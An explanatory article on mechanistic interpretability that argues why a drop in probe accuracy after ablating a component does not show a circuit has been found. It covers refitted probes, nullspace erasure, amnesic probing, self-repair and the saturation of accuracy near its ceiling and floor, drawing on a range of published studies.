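# Why probe accuracy alone cannot show that a circuit has been found

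## Probes, ablation and the claim that a circuit has been found

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a network's weights automatically, and no engineer assigns a job to any particular part, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does. They often look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that they believe carries out a specified computation, such as working out whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

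Researchers sometimes look for a circuit by combining probing with ablation. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen variable from the network's internal activations. They then ablate, or disable, parts of the network and check whether the probe still predicts the variable. The part whose removal lowers the probe's accuracy most becomes the candidate circuit. This method takes little compute and gives one number per component, but the same number can have several quite different causes.

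### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each usually containing several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. For example, at the last word of a question, it can bring in information from the position where a name appeared. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

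Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each reads the current vector and adds its own output, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the residual stream after layer L is

r_L = r_0 + (all head outputs up to layer L) + (all MLP outputs up to layer L),

where r_0 is the token's starting vector. After the last layer the network converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every possible next token. An activation, in what follows, is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input.

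### Reading a variable with a probe

To build a linear probe, researchers freeze the network, run it on inputs labeled with the value of some variable z, and store the activation h at layer L for each input. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b predicts z.

Researchers test the probe on held-out inputs, which they did not use to fit it, because a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. Its accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the score achievable by guessing without access to the activations. If z, the variable being predicted, splits the inputs evenly between two values, chance is 50%. If nine inputs in ten share one value, a probe can score 90% by always predicting that value, without using any information from the activations.

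Probe accuracy well above chance shows that h carries information about z that a linear classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. They recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal experiments must then confirm.

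The word "probe" can also mean a test task, which can mislead readers who move between papers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports "probe accuracy" after removing attention heads, where the probe is a task in which the model must reproduce a secret codeword given earlier in the text. This accuracy measures how well the model itself does the task, with no separate classifier involved.

### Ablation

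An ablation replaces a component's output, or some part of an activation, so that it no longer carries its usual information. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes this as ã_h,t(x) = 0 for every head h in the ablated set, at every position t and for every input x, with all other heads unchanged. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which keeps what is constant about the output and discards what varies between inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the same component's output on a different input.

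The choice of replacement affects how much else in the model is disrupted, and *Thinking Sparks!* acknowledges that mean or counterfactual replacements are often preferable for reconstructing a minimal circuit on tightly controlled prompts. In some cases the choice hardly matters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined heads that a model needs for "off-by-one" addition, in which examples in the prompt lead it to give answers one higher than the true sums. The main experiments replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a run on ordinary addition. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0% and ordinary addition accuracy rose to 100%, and replacing the outputs with zeros or means gave the same result.

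Researchers can also remove a single direction from an activation and leave every component in place. For a unit vector w, the new activation is

h' = h − (h·w)w.

The term (h·w)w is the part of h along w. If h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h·w = 2 and h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along w. If w is a probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, that probe now gives every input the same score. However, *Refit the Probe* (2026) finds that the information the probe used is still in the activation. *H-Probes* (2026) uses the general form, h' = (I − P_H)h, where P_H projects onto a subspace of several dimensions. It measures the effect by regenerating the model's answers and counting how many are still right.

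### The ablate-and-probe procedure

The search for a circuit by probe accuracy runs as follows.

1. Choose a target variable z and label a set of inputs with its value.
2. Run the intact network, record the activations at layer L, train a probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the held-out rest. Call this A(clean).
3. Ablate one component C at or before layer L, and run the held-out inputs through the damaged network.
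4. Measure accuracy at layer L again, with either the original probe (a frozen probe) or a new one fitted to the ablated network's activations (a refitted probe). Call this A(ablated).
5. Compute the drop, A(clean) − A(ablated), repeat for every component, and rank the components by it.

Suppose z splits the inputs evenly and a probe for z is 96% accurate before any heads are removed. Removing one head lowers the probe's accuracy to 61%, while removing any other head lowers it by at most three points. These results alone would not show that this head is the circuit for z.

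Step 3 is limited to components "at or before layer L" because of the architecture. The activation at layer L is a sum of terms from layers up to L, and on a fixed input, later layers do not affect it. Ablating a component after L therefore leaves the probe's input unchanged. The drop in probe accuracy is exactly zero however important the component is, so it provides no evidence about the component. The same is true within a layer. If the probe's input is the residual stream between the attention heads and the MLP, ablating that layer's MLP cannot change the probe's accuracy.

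In the reverse form, researchers keep the candidate circuit and ablate everything else, and the test succeeds if accuracy is preserved. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, built a version for BERT, an early language model. They used gradient descent to find a continuous mask over the model's weights that kept accuracy high on a linguistic task, with a penalty that pushed as many weights as possible to zero. The remaining subnetwork labelled words by part of speech with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary probe with one hidden layer. On dependency parsing, which recovers the grammatical links between words, the subnetwork scored 86.9 and the probe 76.7.

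These are good results for a probing method, but they should be treated with care as evidence of a circuit. Cao and colleagues trained the final classification layer together with the mask, so the search could fit the subnetwork and the classification layer to each other. When they reset the encoder's weights to random values and kept only the word embeddings, the same search still reached 87.5% on part-of-speech tagging. Much of that task depends on which word is present, and the embeddings alone provide that information. Parsing accuracy fell to 54.3 under the same reset, so the trained weights matter much more for parsing.

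The two forms correspond to two standard claims about circuits, necessity and sufficiency. The accuracy drop is meant to support necessity, which means that the computation fails when the circuit is removed. Preserved accuracy is meant to support sufficiency, which means that the computation still works when everything outside the circuit is removed. Both experiments, however, measure whether a probe can read z. Circuit researchers more often measure how closely the isolated circuit's output matches the full model's, which they call faithfulness.

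### Four claims behind one drop

Papers that report a large drop tend to move between four statements:

- z is readable at layer L;
- C contributes to that readability;
- C computes z;
- the model uses z.

If a probe on the unablated model has held-out accuracy well above chance, it shows that the information is readable, without any need for ablation. The drop in accuracy after ablating C adds evidence that C contributes to this, at least on these inputs, for this probe and under this type of ablation. The evidence usually doesn't support the further claim that C computes the information.

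A hypothetical network receives two numbers, and z is whether both are even or both odd. One head brings the parity of the first number to the position of the second, an MLP compares the two parities, and a later head copies the answer to the last position, where the probe reads it. If there is no other route, ablating any one of the three lowers the probe's accuracy from 100% to 50%. Ablating the first head leaves the MLP with only one parity, which isn't enough to determine z, and ablating the later head keeps the answer from reaching the probe. Ranking the components by this drop in accuracy gives a three-way tie, yet only the MLP computes z. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to probe just before and just after each component to find where z first becomes readable, or look at what each component's own output encodes. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using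 Circuit Probing* (2023) more directly tests whether a circuit computes an intermediate variable, by searching for a circuit and measuring how well it sorts inputs according to that variable.

Probe accuracy does even less to show that the model uses z. In the ordinary sense, a model uses z when components after layer L read it and change the output accordingly. Probing does not intervene on those components, and the probe's accuracy at layer L would be the same if it did. Evidence of use has to come from the model's behaviour. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* describes amnesic probing, which erases the linearly readable information about z and then tests whether the model's behaviour changes. This method starts from the same probe but measures the effect of the erasure at the model's output.

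### Two studies that use a probe as the target

In *SCIURus* (NAACL 2025), Teplica, Liu and colleagues used probe outputs to look for the source of a language model's uncertainty. They tested whether the components that produce an answer also produce the information about how likely it is to be right, or whether a separate circuit does. They ran the model 32 times on each question, recorded how often it answered correctly, and trained a logistic classifier to predict that proportion from the last-layer activation at the question's last token. This classifier is called a P(IK) probe, short for "probability that I know". They tested eight Llama and Gemma models, with two to thirteen billion parameters, on five question sets that mostly test factual recall. Because the probe uses last-layer activations, every head and MLP is upstream of it.

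Their first experiment was causal tracing, which puts information back after destroying it. In a clean run the model sees the whole question, say "What is the owner of Google Street View?" In a corrupted run the researchers replace the embeddings of the subject's tokens with zeros. In a third run they corrupt the subject again but restore the hidden state at one location from the clean run. At each location they recorded m, the model's probability for the correct first token, and p, the probe's output. If the answer and the confidence share a circuit, each restoration should recover the same fraction of both:

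(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

This rule explained more than 60% of the variance in m for most questions. It outperformed a version with shuffled locations at the 5% significance level in 403 of 414 model-question pairs.

In the second experiment, Teplica and colleagues zero-ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time. They predicted that the model's accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output moved. This prediction did better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but the median share of variance explained was only 0.33, and for two Llama 2 models on one dataset it did worse than guessing the average. Since the loss of a single layer often has little effect on large models, they also ablated random subsets of components, removing each component with 20% probability, and used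 regression to estimate each one's effect. The estimates for m and p correlated beyond chance in all but one case. They conclude that largely the same parts of the network handle the answer and the uncertainty.

This design is stronger than the bare procedure because it scores the probe by its confidence rather than its accuracy, and reports the model's own accuracy alongside in every experiment. However, "the same parts" here often means the same layers, and one layer can contain two circuits. In one appendix result, for Llama 2 13B on a set of school science questions, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 50.1%, which is chance. Yet its output under ablation tracked the model's accuracy about as well as anywhere in the study, with 84% of the variance explained. The probe may still have read something, since it could have ranked the questions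 sensibly without ever crossing the cut-off between "right" and "wrong". But the result shows that a probe's output can move in step with damage to the model even when the probe's accuracy gives no sign that it reads the target variable.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) more directly compared what a probe can read with what the model uses. They broke the MLPs' computations into sparse features, small units each active on few inputs, and traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the logit of the next token. Then they ablated the features found in only one of the two tracings. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features specific to a toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but did not change the model's top next token on any prompt. Removing the features specific to the token changed the top token on every prompt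 and left the probe's average score at 101.8.

Ranking features by their effect on the probe would put the first group at the top, but on this evidence those features don't affect the next word. They could still affect a later one, which the experiment did not measure. The separation was less clean in other tests. For a truthfulness probe in the same model, removing the probe-specific features changed the next token in 25% of cases. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing them barely changed the truthfulness score, so the tracing had not isolated what that probe depended on.

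### Why choosing the largest drop makes matters worse

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The common short version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

The accuracy drop can mislead because it is a proxy. Researchers want the mechanism that computes z, but they pick the circuit whose ablation causes the largest drop. Among components chosen for some other reason, those that cause a large drop might fairly often be the ones that compute z. Ranking by the drop, however, favours whatever disturbs the probe most, whether by cutting off an input, blocking a copy, or pushing the activations so far from their usual range that the classifier fails on them. Having many candidates makes the problem worse. The small transformer in Xu's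 codeword experiment has eight layers of sixteen heads, so there are 10,668,000 possible groups of four heads. A search for the largest drop picks the wrong group if ablating even one of the others lowers the probe's accuracy more than ablating the real circuit does.

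## When the information survives the ablation

If a frozen probe's accuracy falls after an ablation, we can conclude only that this particular probe has stopped working. It uses a single direction in the activation and a cut-off that suited the intact network. The variable z may still be present along another direction, where a refitted probe would detect it.

### Two copies of the same variable

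In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang illustrates this with an activation that has only two coordinates. Suppose z is +1 or −1 equally often and both coordinates hold it, so that h = (z, z). Suppose also that the trained probe relies on the first coordinate alone, with weight vector w = (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction gives

h' = (z, z) − z(1, 0) = (0, z).

The frozen probe now gives every input a score of zero, and its accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. A refitted probe puts its weight on the second coordinate and reaches 100% accuracy.

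The ablation's effect on the model depends on which copy its later layers read. The model fails the task if they read the first coordinate, but its accuracy doesn't change if they read the second. The activation still contains z in both cases, so an experimenter can't conclude from the failure that the model needs z, or from the unchanged accuracy that it doesn't.

The example depends on a probe that ignores the second coordinate. Given two identical coordinates, most fitting procedures would weight them equally, and removing w = (1, 1)/√2 would delete both copies. A copy survives more easily when one coordinate is noisier than the other. Suppose the first is z plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second is z plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by one over its noise variance, here 100 and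 4. Removing that direction takes out nearly all of the first coordinate and very little of the second, so a refitted probe is still right about 97% of the time.

A frozen probe can also fail when z remains in the direction the probe reads. Suppose w·h = z + 5, where the 5 comes from a head that adds the same amount on every input, and the probe has learned the constant b = −5 to cancel it. Zero-ablating the head leaves w·h = z. The frozen probe still subtracts 5, so it gives every input a negative score and therefore the same label. A refitted probe learns a new constant and classifies every input correctly again. Mean ablation would have avoided this failure.

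### Refitting the probe on trained networks

Jiang tested how often this happens in networks trained on three artificial tasks. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and must output at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In S3, each token stands for one of two ways of rearranging three objects, and the network must output the combined rearrangement so far, which has six possible values. In Dyck-2, the network reads a sequence of two kinds of bracket and must output how many are open, from zero to ten.

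The networks had four layers and activations of 128 numbers. They covered five architectures: a transformer, two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU), and two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which carry a running state along the sequence instead of using attention to read earlier positions. The largest had about 830,000 parameters. Training each architecture on each task with four random seeds produced 60 networks.

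Jiang removed the probe's direction and refitted the probe at the same layer. In the first layer of the transformer trained on Dyck-2, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after. In the last layer of Mamba trained on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Both exceptions were Mamba networks trained on Parity, and accuracy changed much in only one of them.

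Jiang also deleted the probe's whole row space, meaning every direction the probe used, and a refitted probe still recovered its accuracy. A probe for K classes has K weight vectors, but adding the same amount to every class's score changes no prediction, so only K − 1 independent directions matter. For the eleven possible depths in Dyck-2, the row space therefore has ten directions.

Deleting a single direction on Dyck-2 reduced the transformer's task accuracy by close to a third. The bracket depth was still fully readable afterward, so the drop shows that the model depends on that direction. It doesn't prove that the model needs the depth, though a researcher could easily have reported it that way.

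### Erasing a variable from every linear probe

To test whether a model needs z, an experimenter has to remove z more thoroughly. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method for doing this. They wanted to remove attributes such as gender from text representations, but the method works on any activations.

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts z from the activations.
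2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, which is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
3. Fit a new linear classifier on the projected activations.
4. Project out the directions that the new classifier uses, and repeat until a fresh classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

The result is one projection matrix P, and the erased activation is h' = Ph. If z has two values, each round removes one dimension. In the two-coordinate example with unequal noise, the second round removes the surviving copy of z, along with everything else in the activation. Real activations have far more dimensions, but every direction that INLP deletes may still carry other information.

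Fewer rounds can be enough if the experimenter removes a direction other than the probe's weight vector, which is the best direction for predicting z but not necessarily for deleting it. In the noisy example, the average activation is (1, 1) when z is +1 and (−1, −1) when z is −1. Removing the direction that joins the two averages leaves only the difference between the coordinates, in which z cancels out. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) applied this idea to gender in word vectors. One projection based on the class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

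INLP only stops linear classifiers from reading z. Before Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to a set of word vectors, a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy had fallen to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. *Shielded Representations* (2023) instead projects along the gradients of nonlinear classifiers, but protection against one classifier may not extend to others. Jiang cites 2022 work by Ravfogel, Vargas, Goldberg and Cotterell, whose erasure method blocked one nonlinear classifier but failed against another.

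### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), using INLP to erase a linguistic property from BERT's final activations. They passed the result to the layer that predicts words and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time, because the input in this version of the test included the word itself.

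| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

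A probe read phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet erasing them did not hurt word prediction. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered prediction accuracy by about 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. Six properties give only a rough measure of correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that information a probe can read at that layer can be irrelevant to the output.

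Elazar and colleagues count grammatical relations among the properties that matter for word prediction, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. INLP removed 738 directions from activations that have 768 dimensions. Removing as many random directions also severely damaged the model's predictions, and accuracy after the two interventions differed by only five points. When they repeated the test with the target word hidden, both interventions left accuracy at 4.67%, too low for a useful comparison.

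### The same test on Parity and S3

Jiang paired INLP with task accuracy in the same way, at the first layer where a probe could read z about as well as anywhere in the network. He measured losses relative to the accuracy that the model had to lose:

relative loss = (clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance).

A model that falls from 100% to 75% on a task where guessing gives 50% has a relative loss of 0.5.

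On Parity and S3, deleting one direction caused a loss of between 0 and 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the models hardly used the information the probe decoded. But erasing the subspace found by INLP caused relative losses between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size caused losses of at most 0.039.

It was nearly certain in advance that these networks needed z. In most of them, Jiang intervened at the last layer, and z was the label that the network had to output. A network can hardly output the right label if its last layer has no access to it. The experiments are therefore most useful as a check on the method. The single-direction test gave near-zero results, which suggested that z wasn't needed even though it had to be, so near-zero results from this test can't be trusted elsewhere. The experiments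 provide less evidence about how erasure performs when z is an intermediate quantity that a model might or might not use.

The paper's single-direction figures are also inconsistent. In one appendix, the drops on Parity are 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, well above the 4.9% given elsewhere. Erasure still did far more damage to the transformer, with a relative loss of 0.945, but the results for Mamba vary too much between seeds to be sure that the same is true there.

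Mamba on Parity was the exception among the ten, with an average relative loss of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.40. In one seed, INLP finished after only 23 directions and a fresh probe then scored 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5, yet the model's accuracy did not fall. The model was still getting parity from activations in which a linear probe could not find it, which is odd because only a normalisation step and the output layer come after that point. Some of the information may have been in a nonlinear form, such as the length of the vector, that the normalisation step made usable.

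Most of the erasures were incomplete. Jiang stopped at 100 directions, and in 12 of the 15 combinations at least some networks reached that limit before the probe fell to chance. On Dyck-2 all of them did, and removing that many random directions is itself destructive. The LSTM on Parity is the clearest case. After Jiang removed 100 directions, the model had a relative loss of 0.965. But a fresh probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, so by the standard of the refitting test, much of the information had survived. The loss shows that the LSTM depended on the deleted directions, but not what would happen if parity were unavailable in every form.

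The problem was worse in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and allowed up to 256 deletions. Only 4 of the 16 runs on Parity and Dyck-2 reached chance. On Parity the relative losses were still 0.71 and 0.89, which Jiang treats as lower bounds on the loss that complete erasure would cause.

### When later components compensate

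In the two-coordinate example, the second copy of z was there before the ablation, but information can also become readable again in later layers. Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they erased it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than probes on the intact network. The projection had removed only what a linear classifier could read, and later layers could turn what remained into a linear form.

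In self-repair, components after an ablated one change their outputs and partly make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter language model completing factual prompts, such as the name of a baseball player followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They resample-ablated one attention layer and tracked how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer.

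In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than it had in the intact model. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a component is unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

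Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary training text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with the change in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

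Part of the repair, possibly 30%, came from normalisation alone. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream vector by a factor that grows with its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the network divides by a smaller factor and everything that remains becomes slightly larger.

These studies measured logits, but the same arithmetic applies to a probe. Suppose one head adds 2z to a probe's score, a later MLP subtracts three quarters of whatever the head added, and other components add 0.5z. The intact score is 2z − 1.5z + 0.5z = z. Without the head, the MLP has nothing to subtract, and the score is 0.5z. Its sign is still right for every input, so accuracy does not drop, even though the head was by far the largest source of z. Recording the score itself just before the MLP would reveal the head's contribution, because the score there would fall from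 2.5z to 0.5z.

The MLP in this example doesn't detect the damage and step in. It applies the same rule before and after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true, where one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in those neurons in steps: λ = 1 left it intact, λ = 0 set it halfway between its values for the true and false versions of a statement, and λ = −1 swapped those values. They then measured how much each of a set of later units contributed to the right verdict and fitted a straight line:

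contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes independently of the varied neurons. If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of the 81 later units the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model identifies which of two named people receives something, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

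This is a simpler explanation than backup parts that switch on when needed, and the lines predicted the results at intermediate values of λ that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit. But they chose the 81 units for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. If their explanation is right, then zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of signal and so release different amounts of counterweight, which makes results from the three methods hard to compare.

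*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from intact models. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers partly cancelled each other's outputs. When one layer's output was stronger, the next layer's correction was also stronger. This cancellation can't be the whole cause of self-repair, because GPT-2 has counterweight heads but does not show it.

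Some compensation involves more than a simple connection between two heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve earlier information. The backup heads' response grew, while the effect of other heads that suppress copying almost vanished. When the study cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads, the backup heads barely responded, so the trigger must reach them at least partly by an indirect route.

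An important group of heads can therefore look dispensable. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Ablating all five removed only 4.7% of the benefit of repetition in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. The study attributes this to compensation, although other heads may already have been doing the same job.

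The layer at which the experimenter measures the effect also matters. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated heads that seemed to help a model tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, and compared the effect with that of ablating baseline heads. Overall, ablating the chosen heads had a larger effect. When the ablated heads were in early layers, however, the study could not distinguish the two effects in the final layers. A probe on the last layer could therefore miss a contribution that a probe just after the ablated head would detect.

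### Reading the frozen and refitted results together

With a probe that was accurate on the intact network, there are four possible outcomes after ablating a component C.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | Stays accurate | z is still linearly readable, in the original form. C may still contribute, if another source or self-repair covers for it. |
| Falls | Stays accurate | The ablation changed the direction or scale on which z appears. It did not remove z. |
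| Falls | Falls to chance | z is no longer linearly readable at this layer. C may have computed z, supplied an input to it or carried it forward. A nonlinear form may remain. |
| Stays accurate | Falls | The refit has gone wrong, since it could have used the frozen probe's weights. More data or a better fit should fix it. |

Of the four outcomes, only a drop in both probes' accuracy supports the claim that readability depends on C, and even then the ablation may have disrupted the activations in general. Partial drops are common. If the frozen probe drops from 96% to 61% and the refitted probe reaches 90%, most of the drop came from a change in format, and only six points are evidence of lost linear information.

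A high score from a refitted probe is also ambiguous, because the new probe can find a copy of z that the model never uses. In the two-coordinate example, if the model's later layers read the first coordinate and an ablation deletes it, the refitted probe scores 100% on a model that can no longer do the task. A mismatch also occurs in unlearning, where researchers try to make a model forget particular training text. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) found that four existing methods changed the model's output, but a probe could still detect the internal signature of the memorised text.

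A refitted probe uses labelled examples to learn where z is encoded after the ablation, whereas the model's later layers keep the weights they had before it. Those layers are like the frozen probe in this respect, though they may read a different direction. A refitted probe can therefore show only that a new linear classifier can still decode z.

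## When accuracy is too close to its ceiling or floor to register a change

A refitted probe can keep its accuracy after an ablation because another part of the network also supplies z, or because later components compensate. It can also keep its accuracy when neither is true, even though the ablation has removed much of the signal. A probe gives each input a score, and accuracy is the fraction of scores on the correct side of a threshold. If an ablation moves every score halfway to the threshold, accuracy doesn't change.

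### Accuracy as a function of the margin

Suppose that z is +1 or −1 equally often and that the probe gives an input the score

x = mz + sε.

Here m is the distance from each class's average score to the threshold at zero, ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s sets the size of the noise. When z is +1, the probe is right if m + sε > 0, which means ε > −m/s. The case z = −1 is the mirror image, so

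accuracy = P(ε > −m/s) = Φ(m/s),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than a. The ratio m/s is the standardised margin. Researchers can estimate it by taking half the difference between the two classes' average scores and dividing by the standard deviation of the scores within a class.

The table follows a series of ablations that each halve m and leave s alone.

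| m/s | Accuracy | Points lost | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.997% | | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.3 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 13.6 | 0.356 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 15.0 | 0.582 |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 9.3 | 0.663 |

Each row has half the signal of the row above, but the loss in accuracy ranges from 2.3 to 15 points. A head that supplies half the signal therefore looks minor in a network that starts at m/s = 4 and important in one that starts at 1. Accuracy can also understate the importance of two heads when each is ablated alone. If two heads each supply half the signal in the first network, ablating either one lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, while ablating both lowers it by 50.

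Log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. The values in the table assume that the probe's probabilities are correct for each score, as they would be after a good refit. Log loss distinguishes right answers given with high confidence from those given with low confidence, so it registers changes that accuracy misses. But it also changes little when it is near zero. If m/s fell from 8 to 4, log loss would rise by only 0.0001, compared with the 0.693 that guessing gives.

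The standardised margin halves every time, and it can be estimated from few examples. With 1,000 held-out inputs, its sampling error at m/s = 4 is about 0.1, so a fall from 4 to 3 would be obvious, even though the probe would misclassify only about one more input.

### Thresholds and saturation in the model's output

Researchers who measure the model's output have the same problem. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) review the metrics for activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. They warn that accuracy can make a real contributor look unimportant because its effect is too small to cross the threshold between a right and a wrong answer. Accuracy can also give one of many contributors all the credit because its effect happened to move the output across that threshold.

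Probability avoids the hard threshold but still compresses changes near 0 and 1. Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and only one other answer is plausible. The component raises the right answer's probability from 27% to 73% if its logit started 1 below the other's, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it started 4 above. The log of the probability also levels off once the right answer is the model's top choice.

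Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each one adds a roughly fixed amount to this difference whatever the others have contributed. A probe's score before the threshold has the same advantage, and Heimersheim and Nanda mention the projection onto a probe as a possible metric. They still consider accuracy suitable for confirming a candidate circuit, when the researcher wants to know whether the model gets the answer right. Their warning is mainly about exploratory searches, such as the ablate-and-probe procedure.

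This guidance is from 2024, and later work mostly agrees with it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) treats the gap in logit difference between the original and altered prompts as the standard measure of signal size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a logit difference over one token's raw probability in many cases. Practice still varies. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses a difference in probabilities and lists logit difference as another common choice.

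### The floor

Once a probe is at chance, further damage to z can't lower its accuracy. A component that works against the right answer may also be undetectable near the floor. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports an example in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier research had identified two heads that lower the model's preference for "Mary", the right answer.

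Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03. They then restored one head's original output at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. To be detected, a harmful head had to lower the probability by about 0.027, but the largest possible fall was 0.03 because probability can't go below zero. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. They detected both heads when they used logit difference, which has no such floor.

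When classes are unbalanced, the floor is the accuracy a probe would get by always guessing the most common label, which can be high. Elazar and colleagues' probe for named-entity types was only 7.4 points above this floor, so losing all the information could not have lowered its accuracy by more than that.

A probe can also reach this floor while a good deal of signal is left. If nine inputs in ten have z = +1, the best threshold shifts to favour that label, and accuracy becomes

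0.9Φ(m/s + k) + 0.1Φ(m/s − k), where k = ln 9 / (2m/s).

At m/s = 0.5 this comes to 90.1%, almost the same as always guessing +1. With balanced classes, the same signal would give 69.1%, well above chance.

Jiang found a severe case of this in *Refit the Probe*, when he labelled tokens in real Python functions with the number of brackets open at that point. Most code is shallowly nested, and only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred in 2,000 chunks of code. Overall accuracy differed by up to 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label. Someone who saw only overall accuracy could think the probe read bracket counts well when it was failing on the rarer ones.

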